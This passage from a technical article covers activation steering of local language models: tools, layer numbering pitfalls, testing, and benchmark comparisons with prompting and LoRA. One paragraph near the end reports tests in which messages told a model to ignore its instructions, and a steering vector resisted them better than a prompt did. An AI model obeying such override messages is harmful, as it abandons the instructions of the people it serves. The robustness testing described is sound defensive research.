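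Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, hosted on a UK government GitHub account, also returns activations and takes a vector with each request. The user can choose the layers, the strength, the token positions and whether to match norms. The software tracks which tokens belong to which request, so one batch can contain several strengths. That would suit the strength search described earlier, where the same 30 prompts run at six settings.

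vLLM can load GGUF, AWQ and bitsandbytes models, among others. Since steering acts on the activations, it should work with all of them, but each combination needs a test.

On a Mac, saklas runs through PyTorch's support for Apple chips. MLX, Apple's own library for these chips, also runs models as Python code, so a user can wrap a layer in a small class that adds the vector to its output. The user has to write this steering code by hand, as with a plain Transformers hook.

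| Program | Where it steers | What it does | Strength per request | Computes vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers with a hook | Any layer | Whatever the user writes | Yes | Yes, with user code |
| saklas | All layers by default | Adds, then restores the length | Yes | Yes |
| llama.cpp | A range of layers | Adds | No, set at start | Yes |
| DwarfStar 4 | Feed-forward or attention outputs | Scales the part along a direction | No, set at start | Yes |
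| vLLM Hook | Chosen layers | Depends on the chosen method | Yes | No, but saves activations |
| vLLM-lens | Chosen layers and tokens | Adds, with optional norm matching | Yes | No, but returns activations |

### Storing the vector as a bias

Braun describes steering as adding a learned bias to the residual stream. A bias is a constant that a layer adds to the result of a matrix multiplication. In a Llama, Mistral or Qwen model, the last step of a layer multiplies some activations x by a matrix W and adds the result to the stream. With αv as the bias, the layer's output becomes

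$$h + (Wx + \alpha v) = (h + Wx) + \alpha v$$

This is the same as steering after the layer, and it needs no hook. In a 16-bit Transformers model it takes two lines:

```python
down = model.model.layers[12].mlp.down_proj
down.bias = torch.nn.Parameter((alpha * v).to(down.weight))
```

The bias steers every token, including those in the prompt, and changing the steering strength means editing the model. Most of these models have no bias at this point in the network, so a program that loads a saved copy may ignore the added one. The method also fails in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because they rescale the feed-forward output before adding it to the stream, which would rescale the vector too. A bias also can't reproduce steering in saklas or DwarfStar 4, where the change depends on the activations.

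### Mismatches between programs

A vector that works in one program can fail in another running the same model. A common cause is that programs number layers differently. Transformers numbers its layers from 0, but its list of hidden states starts with the input embeddings, so the output of layer 12 is at index 13. A llama.cpp vector file has one vector fewer than the model has layers. Vectors from neighbouring layers often point in similar directions, so an error of one layer may weaken steering without making it obviously fail.

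Programs can also fail without an error message. *Creative Writing Control Vectors*, a collection of ready-made vectors, warns that llama.cpp would load only the first of several vector files if their last layer numbers didn't match. Updating llama.cpp fixed the problem.

The vector also has to come from the same point inside the layer as the one where it is applied. The output of layer 11 is the input of layer 12, so a hook before layer 12 can replace a hook after layer 11. But a direction taken from a feed-forward output, as in DwarfStar 4, describes only that block's update to the residual stream. The full residual stream has a different magnitude and may represent the behaviour in a different direction.

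Chat templates are easy to get wrong. Chat models take input with special markers around each message, but the llama.cpp tool uses the text exactly as written, so the user has to type the markers into the contrast pairs. Even the example in llama.cpp's documentation has an end-of-message marker from another format in its prompt for a Llama 3 model.

Apart from transferring vectors to a quantised model, numerical precision matters mainly for weak pushes. Gemma-2-9B's residual norm is 403 over 3,584 entries, so a typical entry is about 6.7. At that size, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, represents numbers in steps of 0.03. A push of length 4, spread evenly, changes each entry by 0.07, so rounding distorts it. At length 40 the change is 0.67 and rounding hardly matters.

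#### Prompt tokens and saved conversations

Unlike contrastive activation addition, saklas steers both the prompt and the response unless the user restricts it to the response. The llama.cpp options above set only the file, strength and layers, and the vector also applies to the prompt. A strength tuned on generated tokens alone may therefore be too high when the prompt is also steered.

Changing the steering strength α in the middle of a conversation does not remove the effects of earlier steering. Programs cache the attention keys and values of earlier tokens, and those computed with steering stay altered. Setting α to 0 therefore stops further steering, but the model still attends to the altered keys and values.

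DwarfStar 4 can save this record to disk and find it later by the text of the conversation. The file layout that antirez describes has no field for the steering scale. A server restarted with a different scale could therefore load a record computed with the old scale for the same text, unless another part of the program prevents it. Clearing the saved records before each comparison avoids this risk.

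### Testing at strength zero

Steering at α = 0 should reproduce the unsteered output. With the hook above, the test is:

```python
def run(alpha=None):
    handle = None if alpha is None else steer(model.model.layers[12], v, alpha)
    try:
        return model.generate(**ids, max_new_tokens=100, do_sample=False).tolist()
    finally:
        if handle is not None:
            handle.remove()

assert run() == run(0.0)
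```

`ids` holds the tokenised prompt, and `do_sample=False` makes the model always choose the most probable token. If the test fails, running the model twice without steering can show whether the output varies anyway. Some programs give slightly different results each time, which can change which token is most probable. In that case, the test can compare token probabilities instead of text.

This test catches errors in the steering code, such as a change of number format, but it can't detect a wrong layer or a reversed vector. In DwarfStar 4 it reveals even less, because a scale of zero makes the program skip the steering code. Three more runs cover most of what remains:

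1. Steer at a strength that should ruin the text. If nothing changes, the vector isn't reaching the model.
2. Try a moderate strength with both signs. The behaviour should increase with one and decrease with the other. PCA directions have no natural sign, and in DwarfStar 4 a negative scale amplifies the behaviour.
3. Repeat one of these moderate runs in the program that computed the vector, with the same prompt tokens, layer and steered positions. If the effect is much stronger there, try the neighbouring layers in the new program, then check the vector's length and the chat template.

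## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning on a local machine

Anyone who can steer a local model can also prompt it or, with enough memory, fine-tune it. When a topic can be described in a sentence, a prompt usually works better than a steering vector, even on a 2-billion-parameter model. Steering does better relative to prompting on smaller models, and combining a vector with a prompt often gives more control than using either alone. Vectors trained by gradient descent work much better than those computed as a difference of means, but they take more memory and time to make.

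### Prompting against the difference of means

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared these methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used 500 concepts, mostly topics and kinds of wording, for each of two layers per model. A language model gave every answer three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it fitted the request, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

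For each concept, 14 steering strengths were tried on five requests, and the best strength was then scored on five other requests. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction was placed before the request. The fine-tuning methods included LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
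|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Training all weights (20 concepts only) | 0.637 | 0.714 | | |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find the direction for its bridge demonstration. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought the scores for steering with sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's on Gemma-2-9B by using labelled text to choose the patterns and tuning the strength for each one, but prompting still did better.

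The difference-of-means scores may be lower than a careful user would get, because AxBench didn't use matched contrast pairs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote the ones that didn't, in response to different requests. The vector therefore also includes any difference in style between the two models, which would have cancelled out if one model had written both sets.

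Better vectors don't necessarily make steering as effective as prompting, though. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher than the difference of means on AxBench but still scored lower than prompting. It did beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Prompting may have an advantage on AxBench because a topic is easy to name in an instruction.

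### Very small models and combined control

Prompting depends on how well a model follows instructions, which very small models often do badly. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, compared prompting and steering on summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed steering vectors for topic, sentiment, reading level and toxicity from 100 contrast pairs each. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in the smaller models and about the same control in the larger ones.

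News summaries from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an average sentiment score of −0.08 with a neutral prompt, where 0 is neutral. A prompt that asked for optimism raised the score to 0.27. The steering vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Prompting was better than steering at making the summaries harder to read. Neither method made them toxic, though toxicity rose slightly with steering at strength 2 while the text got worse.

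These scores measure control, not quality. Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, but steering strengths above 2 lowered it substantially in every model. Some summaries contained made-up facts that fit the sentiment, and at still higher strengths the models repeated words related to the target. This may partly explain why prompting did better on AxBench, where incoherent or irrelevant answers lower the score. On AxBench, too, the larger model improved results more for prompting than for the difference of means.

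Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian got the best balance of control and quality by combining steering with prompting at moderate steering strengths. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to move the average sentiment to 0.5 in either direction. When the prompt also asked for that sentiment, a strength of 0.5 was enough.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, tested whether a vector could replace or reinforce an instruction about format, such as writing in lowercase. They used Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters), Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each vector was the difference of means between requests with the instruction and without it, scaled to a length of 1. They set the strength separately for each token:

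$$\alpha = \bar z - h \cdot u$$

Here u is the vector and z̄ is the average of h · u over requests that contain the instruction. The push therefore moves every token to the same position along u, and a token already there gets no push.

Without the instruction in the prompt, steering raised the share of answers in the right format from about 10% to about 30%. That share reached 60% to 90% with the written instruction alone, so the vector was a poor replacement for it. Using both noticeably improved results in two of the four models, but the improvement was statistically significant only for Phi-3 Mini. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a more consistent benefit from combining them, although some models became less coherent.

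### Training a vector by gradient descent

The difference of means reflects how activations differ between two sets of texts, which isn't always the best way to change what the model writes. A user can instead train the vector directly. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent changes only v to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; h \leftarrow h + v\right)$$

where x is a prompt and y is an answer that shows the behaviour. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model. The difference is that the gradient passes back through the frozen layers and stops at the vector.

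In the toy hotel model, the unfinished review gives "lovely" a probability of 0.27. The gradient of the word's log-probability with respect to v is (0.73, −0.73, 0), and one step of size 1 raises the probability to 0.61. The difference of means was (2, −1, 0), because the kind and harsh reviews differed twice as much in the first entry as in the second. The trained vector changes the first two entries by equal amounts because they affect the word scores equally.

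Training with this loss does not guarantee a good vector. The trained vector in AxBench scored an average of only 0.026, the worst of all the methods. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* later used the same loss with much better results. It applied the vector at randomly chosen strengths during training and searched more widely for settings such as the learning rate.

The same paper introduced a different loss, RePS, which compares two answers to each request. The loss favors the answer with the concept when the vector is added, and the ordinary answer when the program removes the vector's direction from the stream. Each concept needed 72 pairs of answers.

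*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a trained network called FLAS, which takes a description of the concept as input and moves each token's activations in three steps. The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20 for concepts used in the methods' training.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | None |
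| Vector, ordinary loss, improved training | 0.568 | 0.788 | About 2,300 / 3,600 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 | About 2,300 / 3,600 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 | 98 million / 255 million |

The RePS vector scored 0.756 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, compared with 0.698 for prompting. Prompting led by more than 0.25 on the Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. The Gemma-3 tests used fewer concepts and longer answers, but their results fit the pattern that prompting gains more from model size than steering does.

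The RePS paper also compares the steering vector with LoRA trained on the same data. LoRA scored higher than the vector on Gemma-2-2B at layer 20 (0.793 against 0.606) but lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.631 against 0.892). According to the paper, a more thorough search for training settings might improve LoRA's scores.

FLAS also beat prompting on concepts that were not in its training data, by 0.25 points on the 2-billion-parameter model and by only 0.02 on the 9-billion one. Training it required examples of about 16,000 concepts, so a home user would more likely download a trained version than train one. *Steer Like the LLM* also reports that its method beat prompting on both models, but with noticeably less relevant answers on the smaller one.

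### One trained vector for every layer

Training a separate steering vector for each layer provides more adjustable parameters than training a single vector. In a forum post, *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a hobbyist describes using this method at home to make Qwen3-4B-Base, a model trained only to continue text, answer like a chat assistant. The model ran at 8 bits on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, and its weights stayed frozen. The 36 vectors contained 92,000 parameters in total, and training took between 15 minutes and about three hours.

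The steered model answered questions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and often ended its turns correctly. The best results came from 108 vectors, three per layer, trained on as few as 1,250 conversations. With one set of vectors at 1.5 times its trained strength, the model could usually keep up a conversation for six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's messages as well. At three times the trained strength it tended to answer in Spanish, and above about four times it ended its answers immediately.

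This is one person's informal experiment. Another language model graded the steered model on 25 short tasks, and the grades didn't always match the experimenter's impression. Two of the 11 training runs produced gibberish. Still, the experiment shows that a home graphics card can train vectors on a quantised 4-billion-parameter model.

#### Reasoning on maths problems

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) compares training one vector per layer with training all the weights, using reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes solutions that scored above the problem's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six maths benchmarks.

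| Model | Before training | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (under 2 billion) | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (under 2 billion) | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |

The vectors matched full training in every model except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where they achieved about 70% of the gain from full training. These results don't show that a vector can teach a model new mathematics, because learning the required answer format probably accounts for part of the jump from 0.3 to 23.2. Solutions earned a reward only if the correct answer appeared in that format.

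In a follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) reproduced some of the gain by changing only the prompt. They trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which achieved about half the improvement from full training. This vector mainly made the model more likely to start its solution with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain.

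Reinforcement learning is also slow on a home machine. Each step in the follow-up study used 128 problems with 16 solutions each. At 500 tokens per solution, each step generates about a million tokens, which takes 17 minutes at a total speed of 1,000 tokens per second. One pass through the training problems takes about 314 steps, or nearly four days at that speed. Training on ready-made answers, as in the forum experiment, avoids the time spent generating solutions.

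### Memory, speed and switching off

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, so two vectors per layer contain about 295,000 numbers. For a weight matrix with m inputs and n outputs, LoRA trains r(m + n) numbers, where the user chooses the rank r. Applied at rank 64 to all seven weight matrices in each layer, LoRA trains about 175 million numbers, nearly 600 times as many as the vectors contain. At rank 4 it trains about 11 million.

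Training fewer parameters takes less memory. Common training software stores each trained parameter's value, its gradient and two running averages. At 4 bytes per number, these alone take about 131 GB when training all of Qwen3-8B's weights, 2.8 GB for LoRA at rank 64 and 5 MB for the vectors.

Training with either LoRA or vectors also requires memory for the model and for the intermediate results of each forward pass, which the backward pass uses. In the forum experiment, this memory use limited the training texts to 256 tokens, even though the vectors took up almost no space. Some models therefore still need too much memory to train at home when vectors replace LoRA.

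| For Qwen3-8B | Prompt | Difference of means, one layer | Trained vectors, one per layer | LoRA, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | An instruction | About 100 pairs | Dozens to thousands of answers | Dozens to thousands of answers |
| Backward passes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Size at 16 bits | 15 MB of cache per 100 tokens | 8 KB | 0.3 MB | 350 MB |
| To change the strength | Reword it | Change α | Multiply the vectors | Multiply the added matrices |
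| To switch it off | Delete it | Set α to 0 | Set the strength to 0 | Unload the matrices |

A user can also merge LoRA's matrices into the model's weights. The merged model generates text as fast as the original, but the user needs a copy of the original file to undo the change.

Steering uses no prompt tokens, but this rarely saves much. Zhengxuan Wu, in the blog post *On representation steering* (2025), argues that a steering prompt adds negligible overhead in most conversations. A 100-token instruction is 2.4% of a 4,096-token conversation. At 500 tokens per second, the model processes it in a fifth of a second and can reuse the cached result for the rest of the conversation. The saving matters more when a prompt contains long examples, since 2,000 tokens would fill about half of that conversation.

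### Whether a vector still works after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the activations, so a vector computed on the released model may no longer fit. In their follow-up study, Sinii and colleagues tested this directly. They trained vectors for maths problems on one version of a model, added them to another version of it, and compared the gain with that from the second version's own vectors.

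| Vectors trained on the base model, used on | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (under 2 billion) | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (under 2 billion) | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32% |

Vectors from the instruction-tuned versions kept only 28% to 38% of the gain when used on the base models. In one combination, vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did without vectors.

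Difference-of-means vectors computed on one version of a model can also steer another version. Stolfo and colleagues used format vectors from the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to steer the base versions. On the 2B model, these vectors worked better than vectors computed on the base version itself, perhaps because the chat version represents instructions more clearly.

Both studies used versions released by the models' developers, who train on far more data than a home user would. A short LoRA run on a few hundred examples may well preserve more of a vector's effect. But training that targets the steered behaviour, or one close to it, could change the directions that steering relies on. As with quantisation, it could also change the model's unsteered behaviour.

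It is safest to recompute the vector after any fine-tuning. This takes a few minutes if you have kept the contrast pairs, so they are worth saving with the vector. If you fine-tuned with LoRA, its matrices have to be loaded while you record the activations, or you will get the old vector again. Without the pairs, it is safer to test the old vector at several strengths before relying on it. The code for comparing transferred and refitted vectors can also compare the old vector with the recomputed one, but a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that they have the same effect.

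### When a vector is worth adding

A vector is most useful when the strength of a behaviour matters. Stolfo and colleagues shortened Phi-3 Mini's answers gradually by increasing the strength of a brevity vector. A film plot the model wrote fell from 324 words without steering to 228 at strength 5, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. When the prompt already set a limit, steering at strength 20 kept significantly more answers within it, for every limit from one to five sentences. Bhandari and Wade could shorten answers by at most 30%, but they had asked for step-by-step reasoning, which leaves less to cut.

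Steering can also help a model avoid a particular word, which a written instruction sometimes fails to do. Stolfo and colleagues computed vectors from instructions to leave a word out, but these made the word more likely, presumably because the instruction contains it. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked better. Twenty examples per word were enough, and the unwanted words became less frequent whether or not the prompt also banned them.

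A vector is harder to override than a prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* tested this with messages that told the model to ignore its instructions. On Gemma-3-12B, a RePS vector for suppressing forbidden behaviours scored 0.87 out of 2, compared with 0.43 for an instruction at the start of the prompt. In suppression tests without these attacks, prompting did better. The attacks were less effective on smaller models, which follow instructions less closely. People who are the only users of their models have little need for this protection.

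A fixed vector can't convey details that change with each request. In one format that Stolfo and colleagues tested, the answer had to end with a specific sentence, which was different each time. Averaging over the examples to compute the vector removed that sentence, so steering did little. A prompt also works in any program and usually on a new model, whereas steering a new model requires recomputing the vector and choosing its layer and strength again. Some behaviours don't respond reliably to steering, and strong steering makes the model less capable.

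It therefore makes sense to write a prompt first and add a vector only if the model follows the prompt weakly or inconsistently. The vector's strength should be tuned with the prompt in place, starting at about a third of the value that works without the prompt. Testing the prompt alone, the vector alone and both together on the same requests shows whether the vector adds anything. If none of them is good enough, the next options are a trained vector and LoRA. For a model of about 2 billion parameters, the RePS results favour LoRA.
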